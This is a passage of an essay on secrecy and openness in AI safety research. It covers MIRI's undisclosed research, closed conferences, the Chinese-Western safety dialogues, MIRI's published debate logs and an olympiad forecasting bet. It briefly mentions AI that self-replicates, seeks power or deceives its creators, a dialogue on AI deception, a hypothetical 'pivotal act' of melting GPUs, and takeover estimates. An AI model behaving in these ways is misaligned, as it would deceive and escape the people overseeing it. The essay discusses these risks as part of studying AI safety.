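He was not very worried about slowing other researchers down, and he planned to work hard on recruitment. He expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and thought others were better placed to do outreach.

MIRI relied heavily on meeting people to find staff. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said he worked mostly on the undisclosed research, but also conducted most of the technical interviews for engineering jobs, taught at workshops on AI risk, and ran a programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months. Recruiting this way can find good engineers, but it reaches only those who already know enough to apply.

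Hobson thought Soares had overlooked future researchers. A student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its current work to prepare and to find out whether they were capable of doing it. TurnTrout, who was planning a doctoral dissertation on related problems, thought it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew, but that the policy might still be beneficial.

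John Maxwell, another commenter on Bensinger's post, was more concerned about mistakes. He thought that independent AI safety teams could catch each other's fatal flaws. NASA has sometimes used a similar approach, giving three teams the same specification and running their programs together, with the majority deciding when they disagree. Each program will have bugs, but the teams are unlikely to introduce the same ones. Safety teams would not need to share their work while doing it, and some secrecy might even keep them independent, but somebody would eventually have to compare the results.

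### Failure in 2020

In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress on the 2017 research but disappointment with its concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI expected its total spending that year to be slightly more than $7.4 million.

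Soares did not name secrecy as a cause, but it could have contributed to two of the causes he named, because outside readers sometimes notice a flawed theory or a badly chosen experiment. How much MIRI lost through secrecy depends on who would have read the work. The supporter who recalled the delay over logical induction also recalled that academia and industry had mostly ignored MIRI when it published openly. A few outsiders did engage, including Wei Dai and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but mainly to say they didn't see why the approach would work. The supporter doubted that either would have proved it could not work.

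The failure is very weak evidence about the policy, because ambitious attempts to replace the foundations of a field usually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that such projects fail 95% of the time in secret and 90% of the time in the open. Failure would then be only about 1.06 times as likely under secrecy, so seeing one project fail should barely change anyone's view of secrecy.

The private group noticed that its plan was not working and gave it up after about three years, which counts against the fear that a closed group will carry on with a failing plan indefinitely. But MIRI described its reasons only in general terms, so other researchers could not tell which parts of the idea to avoid and which might be worth trying, and another group could make the same mistake. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that for some research areas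 nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed, or how.

MIRI's research direction was also not simply a result of secrecy. MIRI began this research in 2017, and Fallenstein had started its predecessor about two years earlier, well before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in November 2018. The policy may have helped MIRI stay with an unfashionable approach, since its researchers no longer had to defend their work to people who thought it was pointless.

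MIRI continued to publish other work in these years, which allows a rough comparison. It considered two theories its most interesting public work of 2020. One of them, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, concerns the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. In the usual model, a fixed agent receives inputs from its environment and sends outputs back. Garrabrant instead describes a situation as a table, with the agent's possible choices as rows, the environment's possible states as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. Many such tables can describe the same situation, so the boundary depends on which table is chosen. Researchers can then ask, for example, when one agent is part of another.

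Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner that has not considered the correct explanation of its surroundings. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner divides its confidence among a list of hypotheses, and has few guarantees if the truth is not on the list. Any real reasoner's list omits the truth, because the world is too large for it to describe completely. Kosoy thought the theory would let researchers apply mathematical results about learning to many problems that had seemed out of reach.

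Both theories gave outsiders something to criticise and build on, which the main project did not. However, they may have succeeded for reasons other than being public. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, and it presumably chose to release work that was both safe and presentable. Publishing a mathematical framework is also much easier than replacing gradient descent. A fairer test would have let outsiders review a random selection of the undisclosed projects, then compared how long the reviewed and unreviewed projects went on before their researchers found the main flaw.

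### A later team and a late objection

A smaller MIRI project gives more direct evidence about lost feedback. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses Kwa's year on a team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed ideas, because he thought they were too close to insights that could make AI more capable. The team could share its own ideas as it saw fit, but needed his approval to share his. Since the project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, the team could not easily separate its ideas from his. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about where each part came from, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

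Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had by then left MIRI. He pointed out so many problems with the research and its expected benefits that Kwa thinks he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. This is one person's judgement in hindsight, but it describes a case where a confidentiality rule discouraged the team from seeking specific objections from someone able to make them.

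Working in private did not make the team frank with its mentor, either. Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, so the team learned to voice less disagreement. Kwa had many objections to Soares's views but was too afraid to raise them all. Bird Concept and colleagues record that Kwa also blamed the project's failure on the team's inexperience, Soares's eccentric methods and a lack of concrete problems. Greater openness might therefore not have saved the project.

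Kwa suggested that a team like this should work in public until it starts to produce impressive results, then go private. He thought it was unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once, so it would have time to change the rules. Someone on LessWrong had earlier argued the opposite for MIRI, saying that by the time an organisation knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set up a secrecy policy. Kwa's rule suits inexperienced teams better, because they are less likely to discover anything dangerous and have more to gain from criticism.

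Soares later disputed part of this account. He said he had made the agreement with Vivek Hebbar, a team member, and that the others answered to Hebbar and his judgement on confidentiality. He thought he might not have made this clear. If so, the team was following a stricter rule than he had intended.

### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

Secrecy had already affected MIRI's staff before the 2018 announcement, according to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected nonprofit that taught reasoning workshops. Taylor recalled that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect general AI sooner, and that she learned almost nothing about many colleagues' projects. She also remembered researchers being told not to ask each other what they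 were working on, because somebody on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were to discuss their work with an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects.

People also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post that estimated when general AI would arrive, arguing that a serious conversation about it would make AI come sooner. This made it hard for her to discuss the silence, too. In October 2017, Taylor had a psychotic break and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She connected it partly with more than a year in a place where people encouraged her to take seriously the possibility that a blog post could help destroy the world. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, she argued that the secrecy rules kept people from seeing the information they would need to judge whether the rules were necessary.

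That last argument holds regardless of what caused her illness. An employee who doubts that a project is dangerous can't check without learning about it, so the people who already know its contents must decide whether to tell anyone else. A trusted reviewer with full access could reduce the problem, if colleagues believed the reviewer was free to disagree with the leadership.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood in several places. He said the two of them had regularly miscommunicated before she left. He also hesitated to reply, in case former employees concluded that MIRI would attack them if they criticised it. In his reply to her follow-up, in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

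Soares and Taylor remembered the rule about colleagues' projects differently. Soares recalled that various researchers had wanted to do closed work, and that a long discussion followed about whether to keep results, research directions and even participants' names private. He said he wanted everyone to get back to research and told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor remembered hearing the policy from leadership at a meeting and complaining about it, and thought MIRI might then have changed it. In both accounts, researchers were unsure what they could ask each other and an executive settled the difficulties. The accounts differ on whether leadership imposed the restriction, and nobody in the exchange produced a written rule.

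Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected more strongly in a comment under Taylor's post. He attributed her crisis and several others mainly to drug use and to a separate social group that was hostile to MIRI, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. He thought MIRI had been right to worry about her health. Taylor rejected this explanation in *Occupational Infohazards* and maintained that MIRI's secrecy had contributed. Online recollections can't establish what caused one person's illness, and her account does not show that secrecy harms researchers in general.

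The exchange also bears on public candour. Taylor had kept quiet for years, largely out of fear, and wrote only after another woman's account of a different organisation was well received on LessWrong. Her post had more than 200 points before Alexander commented. By the time she wrote the follow-up, it had fallen to 61, while his comment had 382. Readers may simply have found his explanation convincing, but the drop could still have discouraged former employees with similar stories from posting them.

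The secrecy between colleagues troubled some readers most. One thought it self-defeating for MIRI to prevent people who understood the danger from helping each other. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell staff only what they need to know, since even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes. Restricting information in this way works best when managers can divide a job into parts that fit together. MIRI's researchers were still trying to identify those parts, and a useful connection could come from any colleague. Soares had reported in 2018 that unexpected connections between lines of research were among the most encouraging signs, and that he had stumbled on one result while working on something else.

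### Paying for research that donors could not see

In late 2019, a reviewer of AI safety charities argued that donors should not fund people just because they say they are doing good things. The reviewer wrote that MIRI might be silent because its results were dangerous, but it might equally have produced nothing worth publishing, or enjoy believing it had exciting secrets. The reviewer noted that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work, and feared that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive to newcomers.

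The MIRI supporter mentioned above had never relied on outside experts to check its research, and often had not understood the papers. The supporter trusted the leaders' general reasoning, which had identified AI as a danger early, and thought the explanations published in recent years made good sense. MIRI also clearly had important results before 2018 and had been slow to release them. In 2018, Soares said he had solved the original version of a problem about how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons as it does. About a year later he had still not published the solution, but the supporter believed him.

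Donors can reasonably judge a project's leaders by how well they reason about which problems matter. This is a less reliable way to judge the project itself, because the leaders may still fail to find a good solution. A donor who trusts the leaders' judgement is also likely to miss whatever they overlook.

The two also disagreed about MIRI's reports on itself. The reviewer gave little weight to its admission that progress had been slow in 2019, reasoning that charities differ more in how they sell themselves than in how much they achieve. The supporter thought an unflattering report was unlikely to be salesmanship, and feared that without such reports it might one day emerge that MIRI had known for years that the research would fail. The 2019 report gave donors who read it some warning before MIRI announced the failure about a year later.

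The expected fundraising difficulties did not stop the work. MIRI reported that in 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy supplied just over two-thirds of the total. MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser that winter, and the support it received in 2020 and 2021 helped it go six years without one. An organisation can fund secret research much more easily when a few large donors trust it than when it must persuade thousands of small ones.

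Published work had probably helped to win that trust. Two people in the 2019 exchange recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research until it saw the logical induction paper, and then gave MIRI a substantial sum. If they remembered correctly, a single public result earned MIRI a reputation with a major funder that it could rely on later, when it published less. An organisation that began in secret would not have had this advantage.

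Smaller donors could not easily learn why Open Philanthropy supported a particular project, because it too had decided to explain less in public. According to *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth account of most grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default. Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that its reasons for grants had become too complicated to explain quickly. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken him more than 70 hours, plus other people's time, and still gave only a broad outline. General readers rarely offered useful criticism because they never saw the full case, so most of it came from specialists.

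Karnofsky also feared that publishing grantees' plans would help their opponents, that some critics would harass the staff, and that readers would misunderstand work on controversial subjects such as AI. Open Philanthropy still intended to explain many grants in detail and to list nearly all its grants with the date, amount and recipient. It also continued to write about major changes in its thinking. He believed that this would preserve almost all the benefits of openness, and that the greatest benefit was helping others understand Open Philanthropy's thinking.

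A small donor can learn a funder's general outlook from this, but can't always check a particular grant. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did was relying on a judgement whose reasons were partly private, about research that was mostly private. If several donors did the same, they would have seemed to support MIRI independently when they were largely relying on one assessment.

An organisation can tell donors how much effort it puts into secret research without revealing the research itself. On the EA Forum in late 2025, a reader asked MIRI how many hours it had spent on projects too dangerous to describe, what sort of projects they were, whether they were still going, and what had come of them. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI didn't publish exhaustive lists of its work and spending because it wanted freedom to try unusual ideas without justifying each one at length, not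 because of secrecy, and that it sought donors who accepted this. The employee still thought the failed research push had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. Donors could not have judged whether the bet was sensible from the kind of figures the reader requested, but they could have seen how much work MIRI had put into the research.

### From secret research to a public campaign

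After 2020, MIRI spent about two years looking for a better plan, and its researchers debated some of their disagreements with other specialists and later published the debates. In 2023, it made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, while politicians and the public were more willing to listen than they had expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it came to favour blunt public warnings.

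Such a campaign largely avoids the problem that led MIRI to secrecy, because people can argue that an AI system would be dangerous without explaining how to build one. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. By the end of that year, MIRI had about seven full-time employees working on communications and was seeking $6 million in its first fundraiser since the secret research ended. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

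## Closed meetings and debates published afterwards

MIRI published its researchers' debates with other specialists, and other groups have tried variations on this design. People talk privately and later release something to the public, such as slides, a joint statement or nearly the whole conversation. How much they release affects whether the public version shows their disagreements and whether anyone who was absent can correct a mistake.

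### The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute hosted nearly 80 people in San Juan for a long weekend to discuss the future of AI. The institute, a nonprofit, had been founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The guests included AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. All three founders of DeepMind came, as did Elon Musk and several people from the MIRI debates, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano. The organisers did not make the conference public until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*.

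The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept the press out and imposed what they called "Chatham House Rules" "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". Their version was stricter than the real Rule because nobody could repeat a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. A guest alarmed by an executive's remark could not report it, even anonymously, unless the executive agreed. Their version was looser about attendance, since the Institute later published the participants' names and a group photograph.

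One session at the conference asked whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was science or fiction. Bostrom and Musk were among the speakers, and Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg sat on the panel. Most of the conference's speakers later posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). Readers could dispute a posted talk but could not learn whether Legg had objected to it on the panel, or what the discussion groups on the beach concluded.

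The conference's stated goal was to identify promising research directions, and its main public products were an open letter and a list of research priorities for making AI "robust and beneficial". According to a participant's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, the letter circulated at the conference. A text therefore existed before the conference ended, and outsiders can't tell how much the discussions changed it. The list gave researchers elsewhere an agenda to adopt or criticise, but didn't show which problems the participants had considered and rejected.

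Meeting in private may well have helped company researchers discuss catastrophic risks when the subject could still embarrass them. The Institute says the rules were meant to encourage candour, but its account includes no participant's report on whether they worked.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Puerto Rico speakers could each publish their own slides, but participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, publish a jointly signed statement. Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

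| Meeting | Subject | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Risks from advanced AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or enables cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
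| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing before release, controls on access, and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material |

The guests include people from AI companies and politics as well as academics. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research among those who signed the Beijing red lines. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting on its second day, when the scientists presented their statement to policymakers. In Beijing, the scientists had presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who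 "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. The organisers did not publish any doubts the officials raised or promises they made.

There is a reasonable case for holding such meetings in private. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that talks between governments can't escape politics, while exchanges led by scientists have made safety discussions less political. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, advises organisers not to disclose who said what. Its *International AI safety dialogues* adds that participants should understand the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise, a guest who heard a company researcher call for caution might feel deceived when the company carried on as before.

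IAPS says only that a Chatham House rule "might" help people speak freely. The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues do not describe the confidentiality rules or any disagreements, and quote no participant on whether privacy made the talks franker. Privacy probably helped, since a Chinese professor and an Anthropic employee have obvious reasons to be careful in public, but the published record doesn't establish that it did.

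A consensus statement leaves out most of what a reader needs to find a mistake in the group's reasoning. Readers can't see who objected, what wording the group dropped, or whether anyone attended and declined to sign. In the London statement, for example, the signatories warned that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". This forecast has a deadline but no probability, and people could argue for a long time about which capabilities count.

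The London signatories also asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems from criminals and terrorists, but did not ask them to limit their own use of AI for cyberattacks. Chinese and American experts can agree more easily about a common enemy than about each other's armed forces. Perhaps somebody raised state cyberattacks and the others thought the subject would prevent agreement, or perhaps nobody raised it because the meeting was about something else. These two explanations would suggest quite different things about how frank the meeting was.

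People who were absent can at least check the published text. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news page from Zhang's institute, prints the London statement in English with its official Chinese translation, and the two differ. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English definition of a non-state actor covers criminals and other "non-governmental entities", while the Chinese one covers people who act without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's behalf could therefore fit only the English definition.

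The figures look like a translation error, which any bilingual reader could report. The difference in definitions might be another error or a compromise, and only people who know what the group agreed can tell which.

Organisers can publish a summary of a meeting without requiring everyone to agree on the text. In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop on safety testing for more than 20 specialists. They published a summary of "some common views", without names, and warned that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. A summary like this can include a point that half the participants rejected. But nobody has to defend the point afterwards, and readers can't tell whether the people who knew most about it agreed with it.

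### MIRI's chat-room debates of 2021

The public could not read what Yudkowsky and Christiano said to each other at the Puerto Rico conference, but their later disagreements are available almost word for word. From September to November 2021, MIRI hosted a series of debates on a private Discord chat server. Yudkowsky's main opponents were Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Others also took part, including Soares and Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra.

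MIRI described the published logs as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". For the first debate, the editors corrected typos, moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow, and removed the names of people who preferred not to be cited, but removed nothing else of substance. Readers can therefore see who disagreed with whom, and often the message where the disagreement became clear.

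In that debate, Ngo thought that AI systems might do much of the work of making later systems safe. Yudkowsky believed that somebody would have to use an early, powerful AI for a "pivotal act", an action that would stop everyone else from destroying the world with AI. Ngo suggested that the AI could perform this act by making faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that both were more dangerous than having it design microscopic machines. Ngo called this a crux, a point on which his wider opinion depended. Shah later wished they had spent more time on it.

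Shah wrote a summary for the Alignment Newsletter and emailed a draft to Yudkowsky and Ngo. The draft began by describing Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky objected that he had been answering Ngo's particular questions and would have emphasised other points to someone else. The published version, in *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), uses the phrase "His argument in this dialogue" instead.

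Yudkowsky also complained that Shah had described him as calling Ngo's proposal "plausible", when he thought it was not plausible at all. Shah replied by quoting Yudkowsky's description of it as among "the more plausible" miracles that people had specified in advance. MIRI published these emails too, so readers can judge whether Shah misunderstood or Yudkowsky was unclear, which they could not do if they had only the final summary, as they do after a closed conference.

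### A forecast that outsiders could check

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected a "soft takeoff", in which developers steadily scale up existing methods and the effects on the world grow fairly predictably. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", in which a hard-to-foresee discovery quickly leads to systems that can save or destroy the world. In the private chat, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI won gold in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. After MIRI published the log, a reader commented that this would make a great bet, and Yudkowsky and Christiano worked out their predictions in the public comments.

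Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI could win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano began at 4%. He then looked through ten past contests and thought a very impressive program would probably fail at four, might just manage four more, and had a realistic chance at two. He wrote that he was "feeling bad about my 4%" and deserved to lose some credit for it. He raised his estimate for a gold medal to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

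In early 2022, Christiano restated the predictions in a public post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and explained how he would score them. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence (log₂ 2 = 1), because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (16% versus 8%). If no AI won, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome was only about 1.10 times Yudkowsky's (92% versus 84%).

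Readers soon found problems. Christiano's rule for identifying the hardest problem in advance was based on each problem's position in the contest and its branch of mathematics. One commenter pointed out that the rule might select an inequality that is hard for a student but that software could prove in one line. Christiano agreed that this could well be right. He guessed there was perhaps a 10% chance that such an inequality would turn up as the hardest problem in one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. The combined chance of 5% was already higher than the 4% he had given for all the ways an AI might succeed.

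A commenter who had served on the jury of another elite mathematics contest thought the gap between 4% and 8% was too small. The commenter's example was the 2015 olympiad, where specialised programs might have solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, while making no progress on the hardest. Christiano agreed that solving the hardest problem was quite a bit harder than winning a gold medal.

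Christiano had also written that a reader who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if an AI won gold. Another commenter thought this far too strong, since neither man had studied the question for long, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that his advice was unreasonable and moved it to a footnote. He did not change his probabilities, having already said he did not plan to revise them again.

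Several outsiders thought both debaters' estimates were too low. One gave 30%, and another guessed that most people working in deep learning would estimate more than 16%. A reader opened a public betting market on the question, where the probability was 58% before one trader pushed it down to 40%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result. The mathematician Daniel Litt later said in Epoch AI's interview *Daniel Litt* that basically every frontier model had won gold at the latest olympiad.

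Readers could also hold Christiano to what he had said would change his mind. In 2022, he wrote that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

The bet did little to settle the larger argument, as Christiano had warned. Companies had invested little in theorem-proving, so there was hardly any trend for a soft takeoff to continue. The two men had failed to find a better test. Yudkowsky said Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noticed that Yudkowsky could win only when the end of the world was already close.

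After the olympiad result, one commenter admitted to losing track of what Christiano and Yudkowsky had originally disagreed about. Another reader went back to their debate on takeoff and thought Christiano had done slightly better, because he had expected more investment and revenue and smoother improvement in coding. The reader found this hard to judge, since Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. Outsiders can score a forecast years later only if someone states a number. Yudkowsky gave his in public, after a reader suggested the bet.

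### Speaking for a transcript

MIRI's introduction to the logs does not include the speakers' views on whether the private server made them franker. They were blunt in the logs. Yudkowsky told Ngo, for example, that his estimates had "a predictable bias" because he did not know what proving theorems really requires. But many of the same people were also frank on public forums, where Christiano admitted his embarrassment about the 4%, so privacy may not be the reason for their bluntness.

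Yudkowsky held back at least one important idea. His example of a pivotal act was using tiny self-replicating machines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he had a different, safer act in mind, but that it was also politically unacceptable to propose. He used the GPU example because he could tell anyone who was outraged that he did not plan to do it. He had developed this habit for other audiences and kept it in the private chat, so neither Ngo nor later readers could look for flaws in the plan he favoured.

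The right to edit may make speakers more willing to take risks. In a follow-up conversation, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander began by saying he assumed they could both edit the logs before release. A speaker with this right can try out a clumsy argument and delete it later. The speaker can also delete the other person's refutation, so readers need to know what the editors changed, as MIRI told them for the first debate.

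Raw transcripts also have drawbacks. Yudkowsky had arrived at the first debate with answers to objections that Ngo did not raise, and when he reread the log he thought he looked evasive. He added a note explaining this but left the exchange unchanged. The logs are also very long, and Yudkowsky expected many people to know them mainly through summaries. At least one LessWrong reader would have preferred the participants to work out their disagreements about what to do next, which might have had more influence on what researchers chose to study.

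Participants in the Chinese and Western dialogues could hardly publish a full transcript, since some of them would have to answer to a government or an employer for what they said. But they could publish a list, without names, of the main points they couldn't agree on, alongside the statement they all signed. Outside specialists would then know which questions were still open and could send evidence before the next meeting.

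## What researchers say about extinction risk in private and in public

Someone who speaks frankly at a closed meeting may be much more careful with a journalist or a senator. The belief that AI could kill everyone is especially awkward to state in public because it sounds like science fiction, and because many of the people who hold it work for companies that build AI or hope to advise governments about AI.

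### How a common belief can look rare

In 1987, the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived public pressure. This goes further than self-censorship, as when a researcher who fears extinction tells a conference panel that the worry is overblown instead of just keeping quiet. Kuran used a related term, "knowledge falsification", for misrepresenting what one believes to be true.

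A hypothetical researcher privately thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. She hears dozens of conference talks about accuracy and efficiency and none about extinction, so she concludes that her colleagues would think her a crank. When a student asks about the danger, she replies that present-day problems deserve more attention. She has to give reasons for this answer, so the student hears only arguments against worrying. Two colleagues overhear and conclude that she isn't worried. If they secretly share her fear, each becomes a little more certain of being alone in it. Kuran thought that if this happens often enough, a younger generation may sincerely hold the opinion that its elders only pretended to hold.

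People differ in how many others must speak before they will. Suppose ten researchers all privately think AI could kill everyone. Ann will say so whatever the others do, Bob will if one other person has, Carol will if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Ann speaks, which is enough for Bob, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose Bob needs to hear two people. Ann speaks and nobody follows. An outsider would count ten worried researchers in the first case and one in the second, although their private opinions are the same in both. Kuran argued that this makes sudden shifts in public opinion hard to predict, since a small event can start a cascade.

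### The charge of strategic understatement

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its beliefs. They had discussed a halt to AI development with researchers, investors and politicians, and wrote that too many thought a halt would be best but infeasible. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people decided to ask for something feasible instead, and worried that they would be taken less seriously if they also mentioned what they really wanted. They therefore chose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

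Leahy and Alfour still called this lying, and also thought it was a terrible strategy. People kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt, and they blamed this on supporters of a halt who had not spoken up. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises to build more capable models only if it meets certain safety conditions. Many safety researchers praised these policies in public much more loudly than they admitted to wanting a halt. ARC Evals (now METR) had presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which made a halt sound extreme.

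Leahy and Alfour attributed the "loudest silence" to Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the idea. Christiano replied to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on the Alignment Forum that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if developers could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another participant in the same debate on LessWrong pointed out that campaigners against responsible scaling were driving a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano on it. In the video, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, so he had evidently already spoken publicly about the danger.

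The dispute was therefore mostly about policy. One commenter thought people had been fairly open about the danger, since the heads of the leading AI companies had acknowledged it in writing. But the same commenter did not think a general pause would work. Another said most serious AI safety people seemed to believe that the world should shut down AI development but can't, and that a failed attempt could make extinction more likely, so they did not know what to advocate. These people would mislead the public if they claimed to have a clear demand.

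The best evidence for the charge came from a commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy while helping to evaluate grants. The commenter got the impression that many of them worried most about an AI takeover but talked to governments about AI-designed bioweapons, because they expected officials to take bioweapons more seriously. They did believe bioweapons were a danger. But an official who hears only about bioweapons will probably fund defences against them, and has no reason to ask anyone to check the takeover argument.

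Advocates also put pressure on each other. Established advocates feared that if a newcomer proposed a good policy badly, congressional staff would form a low opinion of it and be harder for the next group to persuade. The commenter guessed that this made everyone keep to the same respectable message. The advocates may have judged their audience correctly, since the commenter had little experience of government and knew only a second-hand story about somebody in Washington who lost standing after admitting to fearing an AI takeover.

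Understatement is hard to identify from outside. At a US Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, about the risk from artificial general intelligence and whether it mattered in the near future. Matheny said "I don't know", then recommended audits and other safeguards. Three commenters who discussed his answer were guessing at his private opinion. One thought the answer misrepresented what Matheny believed. Another watched the recording and thought that Peters had ended up asking about timing, and that Matheny was honestly unsure about it. The third thought he had avoided the question without lying.

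Several critics objected to calling it "lying" when people had merely withheld their beliefs. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, one of the two authors complained about a critic who had argued that withholding can't be lying, because witnesses in court have to promise "the whole truth" as well as the truth. A colleague of Christiano's objected on more practical grounds that people who suspect each other of bad faith stop taking each other's words at face value, which makes it almost impossible for either to correct the other.

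### Soares's case for speaking plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, whose institute had once kept its research secret, urged people in AI policy to say what they believe. He described a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that this could begin in as little as three years. The guests had misjudged their audience in the way Kuran described.

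Soares's other evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. However, most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book in private was yet willing to do so in public. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap between what politicians say in private and in public, though we have only Soares's account of what they told him. It also suggests that experienced politicians still expected speaking up to harm them.

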